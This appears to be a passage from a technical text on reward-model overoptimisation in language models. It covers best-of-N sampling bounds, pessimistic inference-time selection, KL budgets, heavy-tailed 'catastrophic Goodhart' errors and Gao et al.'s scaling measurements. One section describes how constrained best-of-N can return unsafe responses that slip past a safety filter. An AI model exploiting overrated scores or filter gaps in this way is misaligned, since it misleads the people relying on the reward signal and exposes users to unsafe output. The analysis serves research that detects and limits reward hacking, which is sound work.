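Errors of this kind are easier to control if every action had a reasonable probability of being logged. In *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) assume that this probability is always at least τ and study models large enough to fit every record perfectly. They find that the result depends on whether the model is a value model or a policy model. A *value model* predicts the reward of each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest prediction. A *policy model* chooses the actions itself, and training maximises its importance-weighted score.

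For a value model, the regret relative to the best possible policy is at most

(2/√τ) · √MSE₀,

where MSE₀ is the mean squared error of the predicted rewards on data like the log. This follows from the transfer inequality, since no coverage coefficient exceeds 1/τ. The size of the network does not appear in the bound. If a large network predicts rewards well on new records, it also leads to good decisions. With τ = 0.05 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the regret is at most 0.09.

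The same network can fail as a policy model. Suppose every patient would reach a health of 0.9 with drug A and 0.4 with drug B, and the doctors chose by tossing a coin. A record with health r adds 2r to the importance-weighted score if the policy agrees with the doctor, and nothing if it doesn't. All the rewards are positive, so a policy flexible enough to treat each patient separately gets the highest score by copying every recorded choice. Its score is 1.3, more than any patient's health can be, while its true reward on these patients is 0.65. Always prescribing drug A would give 0.9. A value model fitted to the same records learns the expected health under each drug, and choosing the drug with the higher predicted value means prescribing A.

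Brandfonbrener and colleagues trace the difference to what they call *action-stability*. An objective is action-stable at a record if one prediction is optimal no matter which action the log happens to contain. For a value model, the vector of true rewards (0.9, 0.4) fits either record. For the policy model, the optimum is A if the doctor chose A and B if the doctor chose B. With two actions, they prove that the expected regret on the recorded situations is at least

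τ · E[ p_u(x) · Δr(x) ],

where p_u(x) is the probability that the objective is unstable in situation x, and Δr(x) is the difference between the two average rewards. In the example this is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, exactly the loss from copying the doctors. More randomness in the log can therefore make the result worse, although it reduces the variance of importance weighting.

Subtracting 0.6 from all rewards would solve the problem here. Records with drug A would then count for the recorded choice, and records with drug B would count against it. But in general, each situation needs its own number, which must lie between the rewards of the best and second-best actions. Finding these numbers is about as hard as learning the rewards.

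An experiment with CIFAR10 shows how much such a shift can matter. The action was to name an image's category, with reward 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained one policy model with rewards of 0.9 and −0.1, which makes the objective stable, and another with 1.1 and 0.1, which makes it unstable. The unstable policy model had the largest regret caused by seeing only the logged action's reward. The value model had the smallest, although the stable policy model performed about as well on one of the two logs. In a simulation with two actions and 100 records, they kept the situations and rewards fixed and redrew the logged actions 20 times. The policy models varied greatly between draws, while the value models hardly changed.

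The lower bound concerns only the situations in the log, so a network might still do better on new ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that a simpler method, which copies the choice from the most similar recorded situation, can do badly on new situations too. In some problems with noiseless rewards, its regret approaches half the range of the rewards, however many records there are. They only conjecture a similar result for neural networks. They also caution that policy models may do better when the log never contains some actions, when actions are continuous, or when the models are too small to represent the true rewards.

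## Picking the best of N responses

A company can use a trained reward model without changing its language model. The language model writes N responses to a customer's question, the reward model scores them, and the company sends the one with the highest score. This procedure is called *best-of-N sampling*, and N is its only setting. A larger N takes more computation and makes it more likely that the responses include a good one, but also that they include one the reward model scores too highly.

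*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* by Huang and colleagues, the source of the earlier limit on what any selection method can achieve, analyses this trade-off one question at a time. For a fixed question, π₀(a) is the probability that the language model writes response a, and r̂(a) is the score of that response. ε² now stands for the mean squared error of r̂ on responses drawn from π₀. Rewards and scores lie between 0 and 1.

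### How far best-of-N moves from the reference policy

Best-of-N can return a response only if the language model wrote it in one of the N attempts. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most N·π₀(a). If π_N is the policy that best-of-N produces, then for every response

π_N(a) ≤ N · π₀(a).

The ratio of the two probabilities never exceeds N, so its average, the coverage coefficient C(π_N), doesn't either. The transfer inequality then gives

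|Ĵ(π_N) − J(π_N)| ≤ √(N · ε²).

An example comes close to this limit. Suppose one response in N is worse than the rest by √(Nε²), but the surrogate scores it just above them, and all other scores are right. The mean squared error is then about (1/N) · Nε² = ε². Best-of-N returns an overrated response whenever the model writes at least one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, or at least 63%. With ε² = 0.0001, the average loss rises from about 0.06 at N = 100, where each overrated response is overrated by 0.1, to about 0.63 at N = 10,000, where each is overrated by 1.

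The Kullback-Leibler divergence of π_N from π₀ has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the reference distribution that scores lower than a given response. If no two responses have the same score and no single response has a noticeable probability, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a response from π₀. For the highest of N responses, it has density N·u^(N−1). Hence

KL(π_N ‖ π₀) = E[ ln(N·u^(N−1)) ] = ln N + (N − 1) · E[ln u] = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

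because ln u averages −1/N for the highest of N draws. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, credit the formula to Beirami and colleagues, who proved it as an upper bound for finitely many responses with distinct rewards, and to Mroueh, who relaxed the second condition. It can be far too high when there are few responses. With two equally likely responses, the divergence is never more than ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 3.6 at N = 100.

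Under the same conditions as the exact formula, the coverage coefficient is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2.

| N | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5,000 |

Going from 100 to 10,000 responses roughly doubles the divergence but multiplies the coverage coefficient, on which the transfer inequality depends, by a hundred.

### One term falls and the other rises

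Bounding the regret also requires knowing how well best-of-N could do if the scores were right. Let π⋆ be the comparison policy and C its coverage coefficient. If π⋆ were known, one could imitate it using only the N responses from π₀ by *rejection sampling*, which goes through the responses in order and accepts each response a with probability min{1, π⋆(a)/(M·π₀(a))}.

The accepted response follows π⋆, except where the ratio π⋆/π₀ exceeds M. This ratio averages C under π⋆, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds M with probability at most C/M. Each response is accepted with probability about 1/M, so the chance that none of the N responses is accepted is about e^(−N/M). Choosing M = N/ln(1/ε²) makes the total loss at most about C·ln(1/ε²)/N + ε².

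Best-of-N picks the highest score from the same N responses, so its surrogate reward is at least as high as the imitator's. Both choose among N draws, and the surrogate therefore misjudges each by at most √(Nε²). Up to constant factors, this gives the bound that Huang and colleagues prove:

J(π⋆) − J(π_N) ≤ C · ln(1/ε²) / N + √(N · ε²).

The bound holds once N is at least a constant times C·ln(1/ε²). For rewards between 0 and R_max, the first term gains a factor of R_max and the logarithm becomes ln(R_max/ε²).

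Suppose C = 4 and ε² = 0.0001, and set the constants to one.

| N | Falling term | Rising term | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 380 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bound is lowest near N = 380. At N = 10,000 it covers the whole range of possible rewards, so it guarantees nothing. In general, the best N is of order (C·ln(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3), and the regret at that N is of order (C·ε²·ln(1/ε))^(1/3).

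A sharper analysis could not remove the term that rises with N. Huang and colleagues prove that for any N above a constant, there are problems where best-of-N has a regret of order √(Nε²), up to logarithms, even though some comparison policy has a small coverage coefficient. They also prove that for every N there is a problem with bounded C where the regret is at least of order ε^(2/3). The hard problem may differ for each N, so the result applies to a company that has to set N from C and ε².

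The limit for any method is of order √(C·ε²), which is 0.02 in the example. For small ε, ε^(2/3) is much larger than ε, so a better method could exist.

Best-of-N has a stronger guarantee when π⋆ spreads its probability evenly. Let C_∞ be the largest value of π⋆(a)/π₀(a) for any response, where C is the average. The regret is then at most of order

e^(−N/C_∞) + √(N · ε²).

Suppose a quarter of the model's responses to a maths question are correct, and π⋆ picks one of those in proportion to its reference probability. Then C and C_∞ are both 4. With twenty responses, the first term is 0.007 and the whole bound is 0.05, compared with 0.29 before. But C_∞ can be exponentially large while C is small, when π⋆ puts a small part of its probability on responses that π₀ almost never produces.

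### How the best N grows with the training data

The rule for N depends on ε², and the company can lower ε² by collecting more comparisons. The maximum-likelihood bound for a finite class of |R| reward functions says that the squared error is of order ln|R|/n for n comparisons, with a constant that depends on the reward range. Substituting this for ε² gives, up to logarithms,

best N of order C^(2/3) · (n / ln|R|)^(1/3), with regret of order (C · ln|R| / n)^(1/3).

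This rule combines two theorems and holds only on average over questions. The best-of-N bound applies to a single question with its own ε², while the reward model bound applies to the error averaged over all questions. The two can be combined if the company uses the same N for every question, because the average of √(Nε²) over questions is at most the square root of the average of Nε². On a particular question, ε² may be far above average and the best N far smaller. As before, the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in each question's scores does not matter.

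With a million reward functions, 10,000 comparisons, C = 4 and constants set to one, the best N is about 116 and the regret bound is 0.66. With ten million comparisons, the best N rises to about 1,900 and the bound falls to 0.08. The cube root accounts for a factor of ten in the increase in N, and the logarithm accounts for the rest. Enlarging the class to a billion functions lowers the best N by about a tenth. Halving the regret bound takes about eight times as many comparisons.

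### Pessimism at the moment of choice

In best-of-N, the same number controls the amount of computation and the distance from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the policy that maximises

Ĵ(π) − β · (C(π) − 1)/2,

which is the chi-squared penalty that Huang, Zhan and colleagues had proposed for training. Setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability equal to a common constant λ gives the solution

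π(a) = π₀(a) · max{ (r̂(a) − λ)/β, 0 },

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Responses that score below λ are never chosen, and above λ the weight increases linearly with the score. For instance, if scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and β is 0.005, λ is 0.9. A response that scores 0.95 becomes ten times as likely as under π₀, and one that scores 1 becomes twenty times as likely.

The algorithm can't compute this policy exactly, since it would have to score every possible response. It works from samples, in three steps.

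1. It draws N responses from π₀ and scores them.
2. It finds the λ̂ for which the average of max{(r̂(a) − λ̂)/β, 0} over these responses is 1. Once the scores are sorted, this takes a single pass through the list.
3. It draws up to N new responses and considers them one by one. It accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (1 − λ̂)/β, and returns the first that it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one further draw from π₀.

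A larger N makes λ̂ more accurate and an acceptance more likely, but it doesn't change the target policy, whose weights can't exceed 1/β + 1. In the example with uniform scores, that policy's coverage coefficient is about 13 for any N, compared with about 5,000 for best-of-10,000.

The regret is at most of order

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β

for all N above a constant times ln(1/(βε²))/β. The last two terms are those of the pessimistic bound for comparisons. True reward may still decline as N grows if it starts out better than the bound, but the bound itself does not change. With C = 4, ε² = 0.0001 and constants set to one, the best β is 0.005 and the bound is 0.06, which requires about 2,900 responses in each batch. If β is ten times too large or too small, the bound is 0.22, still below the 0.29 of best-of-N with the ideal N.

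When β is well chosen, the regret is of order √(C·ε²), which is the limit for any method. The number of responses is also close to the minimum. For any method that uses N responses, there is a problem with small C on which its regret is at least of order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, so reaching a regret of order ε takes about 1/ε responses.

Rejection sampling would be impractical with a KL penalty, because with β = 0.005 the largest weight could be e^200 times the smallest.

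Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on questions with checkable answers: school maths problems (GSM8K), maths and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, and competition problems (MATH). A small language model, Phi-3-Mini, wrote the responses, and four reward models of increasing size scored them. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response. The first number in each cell is for the pessimistic algorithm with the best β, and the second is for best-of-N with N = 8,192.

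| Task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | Armo-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic algorithm is ahead in eight of the twelve cells, but many of the differences are within the statistical error, which is about one point on GSM8K and four to six on the other tasks. Its advantage is clearest with the smallest reward model, OASST, on GSM8K. There, best-of-N's accuracy first rose with N and then fell below that of a single response, while the pessimistic algorithm's kept rising.

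The comparison favours pessimism because β was tuned and N was not, but the tasks favour best-of-N. Each answer is either right or wrong, so C and C_∞ are equal for the policy that picks among the correct answers. In theory, a well-tuned best-of-N should then already be close to optimal.

### Is tuned best-of-N optimal after all?

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that in those experiments best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly either was more accurate than the pessimistic algorithm or needed fewer responses. They argue that the theory was about the wrong quantities. Nobody observes the numerical value of a helpful answer, so evaluators usually report a *win rate*, the probability that a response beats one from a fixed policy, here π₀, with ties counting half.

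They similarly measure the reward model's quality by its *pairwise error* ε_pw, the share of pairs of responses from π₀ that r̂ and the true reward rank differently, where a tie in only one of them counts as half. Best-of-N and ε_pw both depend only on the ranking of the scores. Multiplying all scores by ten would change the squared error but not which response is chosen.

With these definitions, the regret in win rate is at most, up to constants and logarithms,

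N · ε_pw + C/N.

Sriraman and Block prove a more precise version. It replaces C/N with the sum, over all responses, of the amount by which the probability under π⋆ exceeds N times the probability under π₀, with N reduced by a logarithmic factor. They also prove that, in general, no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. If ε_pw is 0.001 and C is 4, the best N is about 63 and the simplified bound is 0.13.

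The two papers are consistent because they make different assumptions about the reward model and define loss differently. In the earlier example with N = 100, one response in a hundred was overrated by 0.1, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0001, but the surrogate ranks about 2% of pairs wrongly. If the pairwise error were 0.0001, these overrated responses could make up only 0.005% of all responses, and best-of-100 would return one at most 0.5% of the time. A small pairwise error therefore rules out the moderate, fairly common misrankings that a small squared error allows.

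Exceptional responses also count for less in win rate than in average reward. Suppose one response in a thousand has a true reward of 1 and the others are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Even with perfect scores, best-of-100 finds an exceptional response less than 10% of the time. Its average reward is about 0.19, compared with 1 for a policy that always gives an exceptional response. Yet its win rate is 99.0%, close to that policy's 99.95%. Best-of-N would need a much larger N to reach a high average reward, and that would make it more vulnerable to errors in the scores. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier lower bounds depend on such rare responses, which hardly affect win rate.

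When the true reward is only right or wrong, average reward and win rate agree up to a constant factor, and both papers find that tuned best-of-N is optimal. For open-ended answers, which measure to use depends on what the company cares about. A response that is slightly less helpful than usual and one that promises a customer an invented refund can lose the same comparisons, so win rate can't show which is costly. Low pairwise error also does not guarantee low regret in average reward.

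A large N still causes overoptimisation in this setting. If the pairwise error ε_pw is 0.001, N·ε_pw reaches 1 at N = 1,000. The pairwise error has this value, for example, when one response in 2,000 is among the worst but gets the highest score. Best-of-N then returns such a response 39% of the time at N = 1,000 and 99% at N = 10,000.

Sriraman and Block propose a simple change to prevent this. The company draws N responses and returns one at random from the top-scoring fraction 1/M. With M = 100, for instance, it picks from the best 100 out of 10,000. This selects about as strongly as best-of-100, and no response becomes much more than M times as likely as under π₀. The bound is of order M·ε_pw, plus the loss from limiting the ratio to M, plus 1/N. Only the last term depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows. They show that on some problems the win-rate regret of the chi-squared method exceeds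 that of this rule by an arbitrarily large factor. But M needs tuning just as N did, so they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain dominant where a decline at large N is not a concern.

### Softer choices and the shape of the scores

*Soft best-of-N* draws N responses and returns the i-th with probability proportional to exp(r̂(aᵢ)/T), where T is a temperature. As T goes to zero, it becomes best-of-N. At very high temperatures, it returns a random response from π₀. Aminian and colleagues prove that for scores between 0 and 1 the KL divergence from π₀ is at most

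ln( N / (1 + (N − 1) · e^(−1/T)) ),

which never exceeds 1/T, whatever N is. The expression inside the outer logarithm also limits how much more likely any response can become, so it bounds the coverage coefficient. At T = 0.25, the limit is about 55, and with ε² = 0.0001 the surrogate's error is at most 0.074 for every N. The price is a less selective choice. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the average score of the chosen response approaches 0.77 as N grows, where best-of-N approaches 1.

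Aminian and colleagues also derive regret bounds for soft and ordinary best-of-N. Their bound for best-of-N does not grow with N, but it depends on the largest error on any response rather than the average error, and on how rare the top-scoring response is under π₀. They give a condition under which the bound for soft selection is smaller, though this does not prove that its regret is smaller. In an experiment with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a weak reward model made best-of-N perform worse at large N, and soft selection reduced this decline.

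Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) claim in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for any bounded true reward, the curve of average true reward against N either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. If so, a company could stop increasing N once it saw the true reward start to fall, but the claim is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses whose scores are between the 80th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward under best-of-N is then 0.15 at N = 1, 0.50 at N = 8, 0.02 at N = 100 and 0.63 at N = 10,000, so the curve turns twice. The claim does hold if the average true reward at each score first rises and then falls as the score increases.

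Khalaf and colleagues introduce HedgeTune, a procedure that uses the single turning point to search for the best N or temperature. It needs true rewards for a sample of responses, which a company with only offline comparisons does not have. They also introduce *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of responses, 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the best. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the smallest possible for the same average score, so it is a low-compute substitute for a policy trained with a KL penalty. Like best-of-N, it can overoptimise if μ is too large.

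Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that the amount of caution should depend on how the scores for a question are distributed near their maximum. They assume that the share of responses scoring within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). With κ = 0.2, one response in 100,000 scores within 0.1 of the maximum, and with κ = 5, 63% do. They call the first case light-tailed and the second heavy-tailed, a special usage for bounded scores. In the light-tailed case, their regret bounds favour the exponential weights of soft best-of-N, because only a strong preference for high scores picks out the rare good responses. In the heavy-tailed case, there is less to gain, and the bounds favour linear weights.

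Hsu and colleagues' method estimates κ for each question from roughly the √N highest scores, then uses it to choose weights between exponential and linear. On the same three benchmarks and a set of open-ended instructions, with N up to 1,024, the method achieved a higher true reward than the pessimistic method and did not show the decline seen with best-of-N. They note that the estimate of κ is noisy for N below 50 and that the rule for turning it into weights is a heuristic.

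The method also looks only at the surrogate's scores, so it treats two questions with identical scores alike, even if the top responses are excellent for one and overrated for the other. In the formula analysed for the pessimistic method, the weight is proportional to the score, with no threshold λ subtracted. If scores are uniformly distributed, no response becomes more than twice as likely as under π₀, whereas the policy in the earlier example made the best response twenty times as likely. This form of pessimism therefore gives up more of the possible gain than the original algorithm has to.

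### A safety filter before the choice

Companies often put a learned filter in front of the reward model to reject unsafe responses. *Constrained best-of-N* draws N responses, discards those the filter rejects, and returns the highest-scoring of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how the two models' errors can combine when the filter lets a few unsafe responses through and the reward model ranks them above the safe ones.

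Suppose the language model has a 1% chance of writing an unsafe response that passes the filter and outscores every safe response. Constrained best-of-N then returns such a response with probability at least 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. More generally, the probability of returning an unsafe response approaches 1 as N grows if unsafe responses become sufficiently more common than safe ones at very high scores.

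This can happen even when the models are accurate. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two responses, one of which is unsafe and drawn with probability p, where the root-mean-square errors of the filter and the reward model are both of order √p. Picking the best of about 3/p draws (30,000 for p = 0.0001) returns the unsafe response 95% of the time. The reward model's error can be arbitrarily small, because it only has to reverse the order of two nearly equal scores, so the average reward hardly falls even though the returned response is unsafe.

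A limit on the coverage coefficient helps here too. Let κ now be the share of unsafe responses among those that pass the filter, and let C be the coverage coefficient of the final policy relative to these accepted responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, applied to the event that a response is unsafe, shows that the probability of returning an unsafe response is at most

κ + √( (C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ) ).

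For a pessimistic choice with fixed β, C has a limit that does not depend on N. But the bound can't fall below κ, which only a better filter can reduce. The bound is also often weak. For example, it is 0.35 when κ = 0.01 and C = 13.

In one experiment, a language model wrote 256 responses to each of 714 harmful requests. Llama Guard, a published safety filter, screened the responses, and a separate classifier decided which were really unsafe. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of unsafe responses among those returned rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With another reward model, Skywork, and the same responses and filter, it fell to 6.8%. Cases where every accepted response was unsafe made up 1.6% under both reward models at N = 256. The difference came from cases where safe responses were available but an unsafe one scored higher, which made up 11.7% with Beaver and 5.3%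 with Skywork.

Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier can be wrong, so these rates are approximate. With Beaver as the scorer, the pessimistic version kept the rate of unsafe responses closer to that of a random accepted response. With Skywork, the pessimistic version returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, more often than constrained best-of-N, because it relied less on a ranking that happened to favour safe responses.

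## Optimising a language model within a KL budget

Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged, but it takes N drafts for every answer. A company with many customers will usually prefer to change the model once. It can do this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Long training can take the model very far from the reference policy π₀. To prevent that, the company sets a *KL budget* K and looks for the policy that maximises

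Ĵ(π) subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ K,

where the divergence is an average over questions. As with a KL penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(a|x) · exp(r̂(x, a)/β). A larger budget corresponds to a smaller β.

### How much the error can grow

The PAC-Bayes theorem relied on the *entropy inequality*, which also applies here. For any function g of the question and the response,

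E_π[g] ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + ln E_π₀[exp(g)].

To prove it, multiply by the ratio π₀/π to turn an average under π₀ into one under π:

E_π₀[exp(g)] ≥ E_π[ (π₀/π) · exp(g) ].

The two sides are equal unless π₀ gives some responses that π never gives. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

ln E_π₀[exp(g)] ≥ E_π[ g − ln(π/π₀) ] = E_π[g] − KL(π ‖ π₀).

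Now let X = r̂ − r be the surrogate's error, and m its average under π₀. Suppose that X has Gaussian-like tails of scale σ, meaning that for every t > 0

E_π₀[exp(t(X − m))] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2).

A normal error with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality. Setting g = t(X − m) and dividing by t gives

E_π[X] − m ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), so optimisation within the budget can raise the average error by at most that amount. The surrogate is fixed, so this bound holds for all policies within the budget at once, including the one the optimiser finds. No smaller bound is possible for normal errors, because shifting a normal distribution by s gives a divergence of s²/(2σ²), which equals K when s = σ√(2K).

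The largest of |Π| normal errors has an expected value of at most σ√(2 ln|Π|), so K now plays the role of ln|Π|. A policy that always gives the same one of M equally likely responses has a KL divergence of ln M from the reference policy. A budget of K therefore allows about as much selection as a free choice among e^K options, even though infinitely many policies satisfy it.

| KL budget K | Comparable number of options | Error grows by at most |
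|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.4σ |
| 5 | 150 | 3.2σ |
| 10 | 22,000 | 4.5σ |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 10σ |

The number of comparisons n affects the bound only through σ. With a million reward functions, 10,000 comparisons and constants set to one, the maximum-likelihood bound gave a root-mean-square error of 0.041. If the errors were normal with that standard deviation, the average error would grow by at most 0.18 within a KL budget of 10. The coverage bound requires no assumption about the tails of the error distribution, but it is much weaker. For a policy that always gives a response with reference probability e^(−10), and so has a KL divergence of 10, the coverage bound is 6.1.

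But a small mean squared error does not imply a small σ. Suppose one response in 10,000 is overrated by 1 and all other scores are right. The root-mean-square error is 0.01, but the smallest σ that satisfies the tail condition is 0.23, because σ√(2K) must be at least as large as the error of the policy that always returns the overrated response. That policy has a divergence of 9.2 and an error of 1. Testing on fresh comparisons estimates the root-mean-square error but gives almost no information about σ.

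A company that knows only the range of the errors can still use the bound. If the errors lie in an interval of width w, the tail condition holds with σ = w/2, and the error grows by at most w√(K/2). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) derives the same expression in another way. With rewards and scores between 0 and 1, w can be 2, and the bound then reaches 2, the largest possible change, at K = 2. Wahi notes that the bound also covers changes to a model's prompt if one limits the divergence itself. Limiting the length of the edit is not enough, since one added line can change the responses a great deal.

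### Heavy-tailed errors

An error X is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The average of exp(tX) is then infinite for every t > 0, so the entropy inequality gives no bound. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case any positive KL budget, however small, allows policies with arbitrarily large average error.

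The construction takes a high threshold t and raises the probability of an error above t to c/t, for a constant c. Since these errors are all larger than t, the average rises by about c or more. The divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / P(X > t) ).

With a heavy tail, −ln P(X > t) grows more slowly than t, so this expression goes to zero as t increases. Suppose P(X > t) = 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, and let c = 10.

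| Threshold t | Probability under π₀ | New probability | Rise in average error | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

If the true reward has light tails, the entropy inequality also applies to it, so the expected true reward can hardly change when the divergence is near zero. The policy then has an enormous surrogate reward but is no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove only that such policies exist. Whether training finds one depends on the procedure, and responses with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ under the reference policy are hard to find.

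They also prove that if the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true reward r, and r has no upper limit, then reducing the KL penalty weight β raises the average true reward without limit. The optimised policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp((r + X)/β), which equals exp(r/β) · exp(X/β). Because X is independent of r, the factor exp(X/β) has no influence on how strongly the policy favours high true rewards.

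If the error is not independent of the true reward, the result can fail even when the error is normally distributed with mean zero. In an example from the paper, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 for responses whose true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Nearly all very high scores then come from responses in that range with large errors. As the score threshold rises, the average true reward of the responses above it levels off at 1, although the paper gives the limit as 0.

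Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The distribution of the larger model's scores was roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a language model, and ambiguous on random strings of tokens. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model's log-probability for it was about −1,340. Giving this response 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.4 and raise the average score by only 0.02.

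These findings suggest light tails but do not prove them, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and the tests measured scores, not errors. Limiting the surrogate to a fixed range rules out heavy tails, but it is harmless only if extreme true rewards don't matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, which would have no reason to avoid huge losses if its reward were limited in this way.

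Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, summarise related results for particular families of distributions. In these families, optimisation stays useful when the true reward has a heavier tail than the error, and can become harmful when the error has the heavier tail. They argue that nobody can know the tail of the error, because nobody can write down the true reward, so nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm. One could find that point by measuring true rewards during training, but that requires new data.

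### The case for a chi-squared penalty

The last column of the table on heavy tails shows why the coverage coefficient is a safer quantity to limit. As the threshold rises, the KL divergence falls towards zero while the coverage coefficient grows a thousandfold. With w = π/π₀, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[X] − m = E_π₀[(w − 1)(X − m)] ≤ √( (C(π) − 1) · Var(X) ),

where Var(X) is the variance of the error under π₀. This needs only a finite variance. In the example the variance is 0.75, so a policy with a coverage coefficient of at most 10 can't raise the average error by more than 2.6.

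For light-tailed errors, the comparison favours the KL budget. The policy that shifts a normal error by σ√(2K) has a coverage coefficient of e^(2K). At K = 5 the Cauchy-Schwarz bound for this policy is 148σ, but the error has grown by only 3.2σ. A chi-squared penalty would rule out such a policy even if its high scores mostly reflected true reward. The argument for using the penalty anyway is that the comparison data support a bound on the mean squared error, whereas a KL budget is safe only with the additional assumption about tails.

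The chi-squared method that Huang and colleagues proposed for training in 2024 takes little extra work. It is a one-line change to *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. With a KL penalty, the best policy satisfies

r̂ = β ln w + constant,

so DPO can treat β ln w as the reward and fit it to the raters' choices. Adding a chi-squared penalty changes the relation to

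r̂ = β (w + ln w) + constant.

Suppose β = 0.1 and one response has w = 1. With the KL penalty alone, a response that scores 1 higher has w = e^10, or about 22,000. With both penalties, it has w = 8.8.

### Overoptimisation measured in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true reward changes with the divergence. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models.

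The surrogate reward kept rising, while the true reward first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, and the reference policy's true reward set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-N: d(α − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(α − b·ln d).

The coefficients α and b are positive and differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using N up to 1,000, a divergence of about 6, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

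The true reward peaked higher with larger reward models. Both best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all sizes, while b fell as the reward model grew. Making the language model larger had less effect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same divergence.

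More comparisons also gave higher true rewards, but Gao and colleagues found no comparably clean law for how α and b depend on n. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary responses that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. Their reason is that the true reward would not fall if the error were normal and independent of a normal true reward. It would rise by a fixed fraction of any rise in the surrogate, as in the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that the errors depend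 on the true reward.

In these experiments, adding a KL penalty did not change the true reward at a given divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same true reward, so the two methods can overoptimise by different amounts at the same divergence. A training step can increase the divergence by changing the wording of responses in ways that affect neither the surrogate reward nor the true reward.

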